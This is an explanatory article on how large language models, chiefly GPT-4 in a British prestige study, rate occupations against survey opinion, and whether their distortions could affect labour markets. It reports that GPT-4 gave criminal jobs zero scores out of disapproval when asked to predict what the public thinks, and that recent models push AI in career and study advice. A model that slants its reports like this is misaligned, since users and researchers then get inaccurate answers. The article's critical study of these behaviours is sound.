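# How large language models represent occupations, and whether this reinforces labour-market stereotypes

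## What it means for a model to misrepresent an occupation

In 2023, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands had GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, rate 580 occupations and social roles as an average UK resident would. Its ratings closely matched those of British survey respondents for most jobs, but it placed lifeguards lower, relative to other jobs, than the respondents had (*A Technological Construction of Society*, 2024).

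A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to ask what a job is like, whether a career is worth the training, or which applicant suits a post. The answers suggest how highly people regard the occupation, how useful it is, and what sort of person does it. We need a benchmark to judge whether these suggestions are wrong, and the obvious one is what ordinary people think, which sociologists have been measuring for about a century.

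### Prestige and how surveys measure it

Occupational prestige is how highly people regard an occupation. It describes the job, not the person doing it, so a bad surgeon still has a prestigious job. Researchers usually measure it by averaging many people's ratings and putting the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) describes the best-documented American procedure for rating the social standing of jobs. Interviewers for the survey, a long-running study of US adults, gave each respondent 90 cards with job titles on them to sort into a column of nine boxes. The top box was for jobs the respondent thought had "the highest possible social standing", and the bottom box was for those with the lowest. The survey had 1,001 people rate 860 titles. Everyone rated 20 of these, but each remaining title went to only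 one of twelve subsamples, so most titles received about 80 ratings or fewer.

*Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes* (Hout, Smith and Marsden, 2015) converts the box ratings into scores with the formula prestige = 12.5 × (rating − 1), so box 1 becomes 0 and box 9 becomes 100. Astronauts have an average rating of 7.4 and score 80, while attendants at ice-skating rinks average 2.6 and score 20.

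Some respondents give higher ratings overall than others. One may use only boxes 1 to 7 and another only boxes 3 to 9, even though both put the jobs in the same order. Hout and colleagues used a statistical model to remove such differences. A language model's ratings can also be wrong in level (how high they are overall) but right in ordering (which occupations rank above which). The lifeguard result is an error in ordering.

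The standard tool for comparing occupational prestige between countries is the Standard International Occupational Prestige Scale, which the American sociologist Donald Treiman published in 1977 after gathering 85 studies from 60 societies. It scores 509 occupations, from 12 for bootblacks to 78 for physicians and university teachers. *A Somewhat Different Perspective on Occupational Prestige Ratings* (Henss, 2025) recounts that ratings from pairs of countries had an average correlation of about 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Treiman also warned against interpreting gaps of less than six points between occupations. The same caution is useful when a model's rating of a job differs from the scale by only four points.

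Neither scale measures exactly what its name suggests. Gmyrek and colleagues point out that the American module asks about "social standing", and that Treiman pooled studies of several related things. Their own British survey asked respondents to rate "the prestige of the occupation" on a slider from 0 to 100, without defining prestige. Henss prefers to ask what the public thinks, because respondents may use questions about personal esteem to show off their good values. It is hard to say how much this affected the British survey, but cardiologists, judges and general practitioners all came in its top five, so it seems to have reproduced the usual hierarchy.

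A prestige survey also needs a list of jobs. The international standard is ISCO-08, which a meeting of experts at the ILO (2007), the United Nations' labour agency, adopted by resolution. It sorts jobs by the skill level and specialisation they require into 436 unit groups, within 130 minor groups, 43 sub-major groups and 10 major groups. Employment counts and prestige surveys can both use these codes, so researchers can compare them. The groups are sometimes coarse, though. According to Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 5419 Protective Services Workers Not Elsewhere Classified*, lifeguards share a code with game wardens and traffic wardens, and few people would regard those jobs alike. The British researchers therefore had people rate individual job titles. *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports scores for 576 titles from 2,429 respondents.

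### Why social value needs its own measure

Social value is how much people think an occupation contributes to society. The British team asked 1,219 people about prestige and a different 1,210 about social value, so that one answer could not influence the other. The two sets of scores were "correlated but distinct". Cardiologists ranked highest for prestige and ambulance paramedics for social value.

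The gap matters most for work that people consider useful but do not look up to. Henss describes a 2024 German poll in which garbage collectors scored 70 per cent, level with judges and ahead of university professors at 64. He also objects to a poll on which occupations people most value and respect, because nurses and nursing aides are not, in his view, among the groups society looks up to. Henss thinks such results make these polls poor measures of prestige, but they can equally be read as evidence that people judge status and usefulness separately. Someone may give a nursing aide far less status than a surgeon and still think the aide's work indispensable.

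During the pandemic, many essential workers, such as carers, cleaners and shop staff, held jobs of modest standing. Gmyrek and colleagues cite several studies from the period that stress the high value society put on such work despite its low prestige. Some prestigious jobs may also have little social value. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in 2018 that some jobs contribute nothing to society, though attempts to test this have given mixed results. In an audit, a low prestige rating for care workers may therefore accurately reflect public opinion, but a low social-value rating probably does not.

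### What drives prestige, and who disagrees about it

Treiman thought prestige followed from the division of labour. Some jobs require scarcer knowledge and skill, some give control over more money and materials, and some carry authority over other people. These advantages bring power and privilege, which in turn bring prestige. Since a hospital or a railway needs much the same jobs wherever it is, occupations should rank similarly in prestige everywhere, and on the whole they do.

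Hout and colleagues predicted the prestige of American occupations from the share of workers with at least some college education and the share earning $45,000 or more. Together these accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in prestige, with nearly equal weight. Adding the percentage of women and of Black workers made no detectable difference.

Other sociologists, however, have found that occupations dominated by white men have higher prestige (Wu and Leffler, and later Valentino, both cited by Gmyrek and colleagues). These findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Hout and colleagues, whose regression tests for a steady rise or fall in prestige as the share of women grows and so could miss a pattern confined to heavily segregated jobs. The regression also holds pay constant. If employers pay less for work because women do it, and the public then thinks less of the work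 because it pays badly, the regression attributes the whole effect to pay.

Groups agree more closely than individuals do on how occupations rank. Treiman found that rich and poor people, men and women, and urban and rural residents ranked occupations in nearly the same order. Individual raters agreed much less, with an average correlation of about 0.60 between any two of them. Henss reports even lower correlations between individuals. The figure was 0.40 in the American survey of 1989, and in Poland it fell from 0.38 in 1967 to 0.21 in 2008.

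In the British survey, ethnic minority status predicted people's ratings better than gender or age did. Gmyrek and colleagues compared white women over 55 with non-white men over 55. The men gave lower ratings to nineteen of the women's twenty highest-rated jobs, and higher ratings to all twenty of the women's lowest-rated jobs. Some of this would happen by chance, because these jobs were picked for the women's extreme ratings. The kinds of job each group favoured are stronger evidence of a real difference. The men gave clearly higher scores mostly to machine operators, service workers, technicians and elementary occupations, and the women to professionals and managers. Only a fifth of the men were born in the UK, and Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that migrants think better of the jobs that are open to them. The sample was 77 per cent white, so a national average mostly hides these differences.

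### Three benchmarks

A model distorts an occupation when it portrays the occupation differently from a stated benchmark. The benchmark has to be stated because an answer can pass one and fail another, and much of the argument over bias in language models comes from people using different benchmarks.

Survey opinion is the right benchmark for what people think of a job, but workforce statistics are the benchmark for who does it. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) uses these statistics to assess the jobs that models give to the characters they invent. Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers make up about 40 per cent of the world's employment, but the models' characters leaned heavily towards high-status jobs.

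The remaining benchmark is a norm, a rule about what ought to count. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) explicitly state that, for a given profession and education, a person's gender, race or socioeconomic status should not change an estimate of their expertise. People can argue for or against such a rule, but data cannot refute it.

Suppose two jobs need the same training, pay the same and do equal good, but men mostly do one and women the other. Suppose too that the public rates the men's job at 60 and the women's at 52 (the numbers are invented). A model that returns 60 and 52 matches survey opinion exactly. The same answer is biased by eight points under a norm that the sex of the workers should not affect how we regard a job. Workforce statistics cannot settle whether the model misrepresents the jobs, because they record who does each job, not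 how highly people regard it.

Accuracy and fairness can also conflict mathematically. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested models on two kinds of question. Some asked for a statistical fact, such as which group in America has the highest weekly income. Others described a scene with invented individuals, such as a teacher judging which of four pupils is most likely to get the marks for university, and for these they wanted answers that favoured no group. They measured evenness by entropy, scaled so that 1 means the model names every group equally often and 0 means it always names the same one. They proved that, with two groups to choose from, a model that gives the statistically correct answer 90 per cent of the time cannot score above about 0.47 for evenness, and one that is always correct scores 0.

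A model cannot always give the one right answer and also vary its answers, so an auditor has to decide what a question means before choosing the benchmark. Employment statistics are the right benchmark for "Are most nurses women?" but not for "Is this applicant suited to nursing?"

### Where a model's picture of a job comes from

A language model gets its picture of occupations in two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers have the model predict each next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, and adjust its internal numbers slightly whenever a prediction is off. Text about surgeons differs from text about cleaners in its adjectives, its pronouns and the stories it tells, and a model that predicts text well has to reflect those differences. It will also reflect which occupations people seldom write about. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk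 Utopian Illusion* counts job titles in Google's collection of digitised books and finds that high-status occupations are vastly over-represented and labour-intensive ones largely absent. Gmyrek and colleagues note that the people who write the text are not a representative sample of humanity either.

The second stage, alignment training, makes the model helpful and acceptable to its users. In a common version, human raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This can change how the model describes jobs without giving it any new information about them. If raters prefer answers that are respectful about every kind of work, the model might rate all occupations higher, though this is an untested guess. Alignment training also led GPT-4 to reply that it had no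 opinion when researchers asked for one. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore used a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a given kind of person, in this case an average UK resident. The raters' own views also influence the model's answers, which makes it even harder to tell whose opinion they represent.

### From a distorted answer to a changed labour market

To show that a distortion found in an audit harms anyone in the labour market, a researcher has to establish four things, any of which could be false: that the model's representation of an occupation is distorted, that the distortion appears in answers people use, that those answers change their decisions, and that the changed decisions add up across the labour market.

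A model's internal representations can be distorted without affecting its answers. Fuentes and Mueller found that mentioning a user's race or gender shifted a measure of expertise inside several models, but the reading level of the models' replies barely changed. A distortion found in a test may also not appear in ordinary use. Most rating studies ask for only a number from 0 to 100, whereas a school-leaver asking about lifeguarding gets a few paragraphs of advice, in which the same distortion might disappear or do more harm.

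A model's career advice may not change what people do, because they also listen to parents, teachers and friends, and can look up the pay. Measuring its effect requires an experiment in which some people see the model's answer and others do not. The effect is more direct in hiring if an employer lets software sort the applications, because the output then affects applicants whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

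Even when a model's errors change individual hiring decisions, they may not change the labour market as a whole. If one employer's tool wrongly rejects a candidate, another employer may hire that person the next week, so overall hiring hardly changes. But if most employers use the same few models, the same error can affect most of that person's applications. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that models' evaluations of occupations may feed back into working life in a similar way, but their data are ratings from a model and a survey, and don't track anyone's career.

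## Comparing a model's ranking of occupations with a survey

Gmyrek and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with a British survey remains the most detailed test of whether a model ranks occupations as the public does. The ILO issued it as a working paper in 2024, and the *British Journal of Industrial Relations* published the final version in 2025. An auditor can copy most of the procedure, but some of the design choices affect the result more than they seem to.

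### The survey and the prompt

For comparison, Gmyrek and colleagues included four roles that are not jobs (unemployed, retiree, student and homemaker) among their 580 titles. To check that British people knew what the titles meant, they first asked fifty people to describe in their own words what the holder of each job does, and replaced any title that ten or more did not understand.

The survey ran in March 2022 on Prolific, an online survey company, with a sample that matched the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each respondent rated 134 core titles (130 well-known jobs and the four other roles) and about a quarter of the remaining 446. Each core title got about 1,200 prestige ratings and each of the others about 300, far more than the 80 or so that most titles received in the American survey. The median respondent spent 19 minutes on about 245 titles, or less than five seconds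 on each, so the scores record quick impressions. Respondents could not have asked ChatGPT for help, because OpenAI only launched it that November, but anyone repeating the survey today would have to consider that possibility.

In June 2023 the researchers collected GPT-4's ratings with a script that sent it one job title at a time. The persona prompt asked for an average UK resident's answer and told GPT-4 to take the country's social and demographic diversity into account. The question closely followed the survey's wording. GPT-4 had to put its score alone on the first line and, on the first pass, justify it underneath. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the justification cannot have influenced the score above it. The script then went through the list another 49 times without asking for reasons, and the researchers averaged the 50 scores for each title. They did the same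 for social value.

GPT-4's task differed from the respondents' in that it saw each title alone, whereas they saw ten titles on a page and could remember their earlier ratings. A respondent who had just given a judge 80 could rate the next job against that score, but GPT-4 had no such reference point. This may explain some of the difference in rating levels described below, but the study did not test it.

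### Ordering and level

GPT-4 put occupations in nearly the same order as the public but rated them higher.

| | Prestige | Social value |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, GPT-4 | 54.1 | 63.5 |
| Average rating, survey | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Correlation, all 580 titles | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Correlation, clerical workers only | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Titles more than half a standard deviation apart | 110 | 132 |

The averages understate how much higher GPT-4 rated the prestige of ordinary jobs than the public did. GPT-4 gave almost every illegal occupation on the list a prestige score of exactly zero, which lowers its average. Its median was 59.8, about 14 points above the survey's median, while the averages differ by eight points. The survey's median and average were almost the same.

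Because of this difference in level, raw scores can mislead when we compare a single job. GPT-4 gave lifeguards 70.0 for social value and the public gave them 69.2, which looks like a near-perfect match. But 70.0 is only 6.5 points above GPT-4's average for all occupations, and 69.2 is 20 points above the public's. Relative to other jobs, GPT-4 rated lifeguards much lower than people did. A standardised score captures this. It is the rating minus the average of all ratings from the same source, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread):

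z = (rating − average) / standard deviation

Gmyrek and colleagues standardised GPT-4's ratings and the survey's separately, then compared them job by job. In each set, a score of 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Standardising does not change the correlations, which do not depend on level or spread, but it does affect which occupations count as misrated. The researchers also tried standardised scores based on the median, which are less affected by extreme values such as GPT-4's zeros. GPT-4 and the survey agreed less well on these scores, and the researchers kept the ordinary version partly because it gave the better match. That choice is defensible if the question is whether GPT-4 could replace a survey, but an auditor looking for distortion should report both versions.

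### How good is a correlation of 0.92?

A correlation of 0.92 leaves room for many errors. When two sets of standardised scores have a correlation of *r*, the differences between them have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2*r*), which is 0.4 when *r* is 0.92. If the differences follow a bell curve, about a fifth of occupations will be more than half a standard deviation apart. The study found 110 out of 580, or 19 per cent. A correlation of 0.92 therefore normally comes with about this many misrated occupations, and an auditor who checked only the correlation would not see them.

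GPT-4's correlation of 0.92 with the British survey is higher than the average of about 0.80 between two countries' prestige rankings, which suggests that its ranking is closer to British opinion than a typical foreign country's is. It is also higher than the equivalent of about 0.84 achieved by the American formula based only on workers' education and pay, though much of the ordering is evidently easy to get right. By a rough estimate, a repeat of the survey would do clearly better than GPT-4. If any two British respondents' answers correlate at only 0.4, as Americans' did in 1989, the averages from two separate groups of 300 should still correlate at about 0.99, because individual differences mostly cancel out.

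The list of titles includes human traffickers and online scammers, which almost everyone would rank near the bottom. Such jobs raise the overall correlation without testing whether the model can order the rest. They cannot explain much of the agreement, though, because the correlation for prestige was also 0.92 among professionals alone.

The correlation for clerical workers is probably low because clerical jobs have similar prestige, so errors of a few points are enough to change their order. The same errors would hardly affect the order of professional jobs, which vary more in prestige. The study does not show that GPT-4 rates clerical jobs less accurately. Testing that would require comparing the size of its errors across groups instead of the correlations.

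A high correlation can hide errors in level. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a worker who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of nine, and a model that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, but if 7 is the lowest acceptable score, the worker accepts three and the model accepts none. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 set-ups of recent models as judges of AI-written work samples, not of occupations. All 33 ordered the samples better than chance, but the share they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for workers with experience of the occupation.

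Most of those judges rated more harshly than the workers did, while GPT-4 rated occupations more favourably than the public did. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of social groups for warmth and competence. The models' ratings were again more positive overall than people's, but they broadly kept the human order, more closely for competence than for warmth. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a correction for overall rating level that works for one kind of question will work for another.

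### Whose opinions GPT-4 matched

Gmyrek and colleagues divided their respondents into twelve groups by age, gender and whether they were white. For each group, they averaged the prestige scores for each of the 130 core occupations and tested how well GPT-4's scores predicted these averages. They measured this with explained variance (R²), the share of the variation in a group's average scores that GPT-4's scores account for. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

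In the paper's analysis, the four best-matched groups are white men and women over 25, but in its discussion the best-matched are white women over 25. *Assessing Occupations Through Artificial Intelligence* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024), a short conference version, also lists white men and women over 25. Both descriptions would be true if the women ranked first and second, but including the men is safer. The worst-matched groups are consistently non-white men of every age and non-white women over 55.

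Part of this gap may come from differences in group size. About 280 non-white people, spread over six groups, rated prestige, compared with about 940 white people in the other six. Averages from small groups are noisier, so any set of scores predicts them less well. But noise would not explain why older non-white men favoured particular kinds of work.

Gmyrek and colleagues then tried to close the gap by prompting GPT-4 to answer as a member of the group whose answers it had matched least well, non-white men over 55. This raised explained variance by only 0.01. GPT-4's justifications always mentioned the group's characteristics, but the researchers found no credible explanation of why these men might judge jobs differently. They suspect that the training text does not adequately cover such views.

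The prompt may be another reason. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), earlier studies found that simulated respondents flatten or caricature groups, and that models are better at describing how a group's answers are distributed than at answering as its members. So GPT-4 might have done better if the researchers had asked it to estimate how older non-white British men rate a job. This would be easy to test, and the result would help show whether the model lacks the information or fails to use it when answering as a member of the group.

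### Scales made entirely by prompting

de Vries, Hill and Ruis (2024), in *Developing an Occupational Prestige Scale Using Large Language Models*, set out to build a new measure of prestige. They prompted commercially available models to produce four scales, each meant to capture a different facet of how people perceive prestige, and checked them against existing scales based on human ratings. They concluded that prompting can produce valid measures, "though with some important limitations".

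Agreement with an established scale is weaker evidence than agreement with a new survey. Sociologists have used Treiman's scores for decades, and a model may have learned them directly from its training text. If it is only repeating them, its agreement with the scale is little evidence that it could judge a job the scale omits. Gmyrek and colleagues raise a similar concern about GPT-4. Their survey was little more than a year old when they collected GPT-4's ratings, so the results were probably not in its training text, but it could still have learned from older scales that rank jobs in much the same way.

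In a companion paper, *What do Large Language Models ‘think’ determines occupational prestige?* (2024), the researchers asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to rate the social status of common occupations and justify its ratings. Its justifications included pay, education and training, authority over other people, social value, and how visible or famous a profession is. Research on prestige has largely overlooked this last factor.

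Most of these reasons resemble explanations in sociology textbooks, and the model may have learned them there. A justification can be plausible without describing what produced the rating. To test whether pay affects the model's ratings, a researcher could describe the same invented job with different salaries and see whether its score changes. The researcher could also check the model's mention of social value. If the model's ratings of prestige and social value correlate more strongly with each other than the public's do, the model is probably confusing status with usefulness.

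### Persona, wording and model version

When GPT-4 is prompted to answer as an average UK resident, its ratings are predictions of public opinion. Its correlation of 0.92 is therefore evidence of how well it can predict those opinions, but a poor guide to how it will describe a job to someone who asks for advice. A careers adviser, similarly, may know that the public looks down on cleaning and still speak well of it to a pupil. An audit of GPT-4's effect on users would also need ratings given without a persona or, better, answers to ordinary questions about careers.

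Wording is another source of error. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest trying "social standing" in place of "prestige". *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues which found that models' survey answers depend even on how the options are ordered and labelled, which should be irrelevant. An auditor can ask each question in several ways and report how much the ratings vary. If a job's rating changes by eight points when "standing" replaces "prestige", an eight-point gap between the model and the public is weak evidence of a real difference.

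To check whether the ratings were stable over time, Gmyrek and colleagues collected a new set of prestige scores in November 2023, five months after the first. The distribution had hardly changed, which is reassuring, but individual jobs can swap places while the distribution stays the same, and five months is a short time. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) warns that a deployed model's behaviour can change between versions without announcement, and that studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version of each model. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so its scores describe the chatbots of 2023.

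### Why 50 runs are not 50 respondents

Running GPT-4 50 times repeats one model's opinion, so the average doesn't estimate what a population thinks of a job, as the average of 50 people's ratings would. For each occupation, GPT-4 mostly repeated a few values, and the standard deviation of its prestige scores was never above 8.9, much smaller than for the human ratings. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave identical or nearly identical answers to several nuanced questions however often they asked.

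Repetition does have a use. On the first run GPT-4 gave charity collectors 65 for prestige, but its average over 50 runs was 57.8, so relying on a single answer would have added an error of seven points. With 50 runs, the standard error of the average (its typical random error) is at most 8.9/√50, or about 1.3 points. But this only tells us precisely what GPT-4 tends to answer. The expected squared error, measured against public opinion, is

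(model's average − public's average)² + (variance between runs) / (number of runs)

Running the model more times reduces the random variation in its average rating, but not the bias. Suppose that individual people's ratings of a job's prestige have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure) and that the model's average is eight points too high. The average of a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of 20/√*n*, which is eight points when *n* is about six. The model's estimate of the level of that job's prestige is then about as accurate as the average of six respondents, and even 50,000 runs would not make it as accurate as the average of seven. If the auditor can correct for the bias, the model's estimate will match a larger sample.

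*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops this idea for confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. In one example, six or fewer simulated answers gave a range too wide to be useful, while 18 or more gave one so narrow that it missed the true human average. Calculating a margin of error from GPT-4's 50 runs as if they were 50 people would be the same mistake.

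GPT-4's runs do not correspond to individual respondents. A person who thinks well of manual work will tend to rate both bricklayers and plumbers highly, but Gmyrek and colleagues' script sent each job title separately, so nothing connects GPT-4's 17th rating of bricklayers to its 17th rating of plumbers. Simulating whole people is hard in any case. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared sets of simulated respondents with real ones in two surveys, and none of the models it tested covered the range of real respondents as well as other humans did.

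Low variation in a model's answers can also make differences between jobs look bigger than they are. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment in which 604 people had judged a fictional person in versions that involved a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. The profession made no significant difference to the people's judgements and explained about 1 per cent of the variation in them. It explained 66 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 per cent for GPT-4o. The models may well react more strongly to the profession, but if a model gives almost the same answer every time, even a tiny gap between two professions will account for most of the variation. An auditor should therefore compare the gaps in points as well.

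Using several models instead of querying one repeatedly helps only if the models make different mistakes. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites Zerhoudi's study of six models, which found that agreement between models can hide errors they share. If six chatbots all overrate the same job, their agreement is not evidence of how the public rates it.

### Later models, other countries and other languages

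No one appears to have repeated the British comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, in another country or in another language. The closest recent work, *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), examined which genders models associate with 18 occupations that differ in prestige. It tested 12 models in English and Chinese, nine of them also in French, but did not compare prestige ratings with a survey.

Gmyrek and colleagues call for replications in countries that differ in economic development or culture, to see whether GPT-4 adapts its ranking to each country or uses the same one everywhere. A high correlation in another country would not show that it adapts, because countries rank jobs so similarly that a model could repeat the British ranking and still correlate highly with the local survey. A better test would be to ask the model to rate jobs as an average resident of each of two countries, then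 compare both sets of ratings with both countries' surveys. If the model adapts, each set should match its own country's survey better than the other's, especially for jobs on which the two publics disagree.

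## Which occupations models rate too high or too low

Gmyrek and colleagues counted an occupation as misrated if its standardised scores from GPT-4 and the British survey differed by more than 0.5. By this rule, GPT-4 overrated 60 occupations for prestige and underrated 50. For social value, it overrated 62 and underrated 70.

The cut-off of 0.5 is a convention, and models rate a job with a gap of 0.49 hardly more accurately than one with a gap of 0.51. But most of these gaps are too large to be survey noise. Even the less familiar titles got about 300 ratings each, so if we assume, for illustration, that people's ratings of a job have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average is uncertain by only about one point.

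With a stricter cut-off of 1, the lists shrink to seven or eight occupations for prestige and 21 for social value. We would expect about seven and 19 from the correlations alone, using the earlier bell-curve estimate, so the number of badly misrated jobs is unremarkable. Which jobs are misrated is more informative, because the errors affect some kinds of work more than others, as random errors would not.

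### Lifeguards and charity collectors

The calculation is mostly subtracting each source's average from its rating of each occupation. The table shows this for four occupations. GPT-4's average is 54.1 for prestige and 63.5 for social value, and the survey's averages are 45.9 and 48.9.

| Points above or below average | Prestige, GPT-4 | Prestige, survey | Social value, GPT-4 | Social value, survey |
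|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeguard | −8.8 | +11.4 | +6.5 | +20.3 |
| Charity collector | +3.7 | −14.2 | +14.7 | −4.4 |
| Chatbot conversation trainer | +0.2 | −12.7 | −3.0 | −20.0 |
| General practitioner | +30.9 | +32.2 | +28.0 | +34.7 |

GPT-4 gave lifeguards a prestige score of 45.3, compared with 57.3 from the public, even though it rated most jobs higher than the public did. The public rated lifeguards above the average occupation on the list, while GPT-4 rated them below average. This gap is visible in the raw scores, unlike the gap of about 14 points for social value, where the raw scores were nearly equal.

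GPT-4 made the opposite error with charity collectors, rating their prestige at 57.8 when the public rated it at 31.8. About eight points of that 26-point gap come from GPT-4's higher ratings overall. The other 18 are specific to charity collectors, whom GPT-4 rated 3.7 points above its own average and the public rated 14.2 points below theirs. After dividing by the standard deviations, the gaps for lifeguards and charity collectors are larger than 1 on both measures.

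The size of these errors depends on whether we measure ratings from the mean or the median. GPT-4's zeros for criminal occupations pull its mean prestige score well below its median of 59.8, so charity collectors are above its mean but slightly below its median. If we use medians, the gap for charity collectors shrinks from 18 points to about 12, while the gap for lifeguards grows from 20 to about 26. The usual method of subtracting means therefore somewhat overstates how much GPT-4 overrates some jobs and understates how much it underrates others, which makes the underrating of lifeguards the safer finding.

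GPT-4 underrates the social value of even general practitioners, the table's example of near agreement, by almost seven points. Its average score was 63.5 and its highest was 92.1, so it put no occupation more than 29 points above average, whereas the public put ambulance paramedics 35 points above. This narrower range could account for a few points of underrating among the most valued jobs, but the gap for lifeguards is twice as large as the one for general practitioners.

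### Digital and charitable work

GPT-4 overrated the prestige of only two occupations, data miners and charity collectors, by more than one standard deviation. It overrated the social value of seven by that much: the same two, plus email marketers, chatbot conversation trainers, chatbot operators, people who make online videos, and tattooists. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 overrates work in the digital economy and jobs with a strong element of marketing or sales. Consistent with this, GPT-4 ranked robotics engineers among the five most prestigious occupations, while the public did not.

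GPT-4 overrated chatbot conversation trainers, who help to make systems like it, but it also overrated email marketers and data miners. A general tendency to overrate digital work is therefore a simpler explanation than self-promotion.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because survey respondents didn't know these jobs. The survey took place eight months before ChatGPT came out, when few people had any reason to know what a chatbot trainer did. The earlier check on job titles accepted a title even if nine people in fifty misunderstood it, and someone who doesn't recognise a job may well give it a low score. GPT-4's justification described the trainer's job as one "that many may not understand". If the survey were repeated today, these jobs might score higher, and GPT-4's ratings from 2023 would look less inflated.

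Unfamiliarity can't explain the rating for charity collectors, whom most people in Britain have met. GPT-4's justification mentioned that some people feel inconvenienced or pressured by collectors in the street, but its score of 85 for their social value hardly reflects this. Perhaps its ratings depend mainly on what a job is supposed to achieve, whereas people also remember what it is like to deal with someone who does it. This would also fit email marketers, whose work most people know from unwanted messages, but it explains the rating for data miners less well.

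### Crime, unfamiliar work and the unemployed

The occupations that GPT-4 underrated for prestige by more than a standard deviation include village heads, organised crime bosses, ship's captains, assassins and lifeguards. For social value there were fourteen:

- organised crime bosses, smugglers and counterfeit money printers
- witch doctors, village healers, hunter-gatherers, firewood collectors, rickshaw drivers, scribes and steam engine operators
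- firefighters, lifeguards and television assemblers
- the unemployed

Gmyrek and colleagues call lifeguards the only occupation underrated on both measures, but their own lists have organised crime bosses on both as well.

For most criminal occupations, GPT-4's prestige scores of zero are close to the public's, which were 2.7 for human traffickers, 5.0 for online scammers and 7.7 for pimps. But the gaps for crime bosses and assassins exceed a standard deviation and the gap for pimps does not, so the public must have rated those two occupations considerably higher than pimps. People presumably recognise that a crime boss has money and power, which usually bring prestige, even if they disapprove of how he got them.

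GPT-4's justifications suggest that its zeros reflect disapproval rather than an estimate of what British people think. Its justification for human traffickers' social-value score cited the aim of "ensuring socially valuable, safe, legal, and ethical occupations are well-regarded and valued", but its task was to predict an average resident's answer. An auditor interested in the labour market should leave such jobs out, because people are unlikely to ask for careers advice about them and the zeros distort the average used to judge all the other jobs.

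Jobs such as rickshaw driver and firewood collector are on the list because the study needed at least one title for every unit group in the international classification, and some of those groups are rare in Britain. GPT-4 was answering as a UK resident and may have rated such jobs by how much they contribute to the UK. It justified its rating of lifeguards similarly, on the grounds that Britain's climate limits how often people swim. The respondents may instead have thought of places where people depend on firewood. A researcher could check this by removing the country from the prompt and seeing whether these ratings rise.

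The paper describes many of the underrated occupations as traditionally stigmatised. However, firefighters and ship's captains were also underrated and carry no stigma, while tattooists, who have often faced some, were overrated. The errors about firefighters, lifeguards and television assemblers matter more for the labour market than those about witch doctors, because people in Britain can apply for those three jobs.

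GPT-4 also rated the unemployed lower in social value, relative to the other titles, than the public did. This is perhaps because GPT-4 rated unemployment itself, which contributes nothing, while some respondents rated unemployed people, who may be raising children or helping their neighbours. The study did not test whether a chatbot with this ranking treats job-seekers differently.

### Does GPT-4 overvalue qualifications?

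Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gives too much weight to a job's formal requirements and too little to its social role. As evidence, they cite its justification for lifeguards' prestige score, which described the work as essential to public safety but added that lifeguards don't need advanced degrees or long professional training, and that many are students or work part-time or seasonally.

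The other justifications in the paper support this reading less well. GPT-4 also wrote that charity collectors need little education or expertise and are usually not well paid, yet it overrated the job. Its justification for lifeguards' social value compared them with nurses, teachers and public transport workers, whose services more people use, and did not mention qualifications. So overvaluing qualifications might explain why GPT-4 underrated the prestige of lifeguards, but not why it underrated their social value.

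The lists of extreme cases don't support the idea either. GPT-4 underrated the prestige of ship's captains, who need certificates and years of training, and overrated the social value of tattooists and online video makers, who need no degree. Firefighters do fit the idea, since their training is demanding but mostly not academic.

All this evidence is weak because GPT-4 wrote only one justification per job and measure, and wrote it after giving the score. Education is also a standard reason to give, and GPT-4o cited it in *What do Large Language Models ‘think’ determines occupational prestige?*.

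The ratings for all 576 occupations would provide a better test than a few memorable cases. The international classification assigns occupations to skill levels, which partly reflect the education they require. If GPT-4 gives qualifications more weight than the public does, the gap between its standardised prestige scores and the public's should grow with skill level. I expect any such effect to be modest, because many of the largest errors don't fit this pattern.

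### Advice to go into AI

GPT-4 overrated digital jobs in 2023, so newer chatbots might oversell careers in AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested this in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* by asking models for advice. In the paper's first version, from January 2026, they put 100 prompts about investments, study, careers and start-ups to 17 models. Each prompt asked for five suggestions without mentioning AI; a typical one was "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" Proprietary models, which companies offer only through their own services, included AI in their top five in 99 per cent of answers about what to study. The study prompts asked about skills and topics as well as whole fields.

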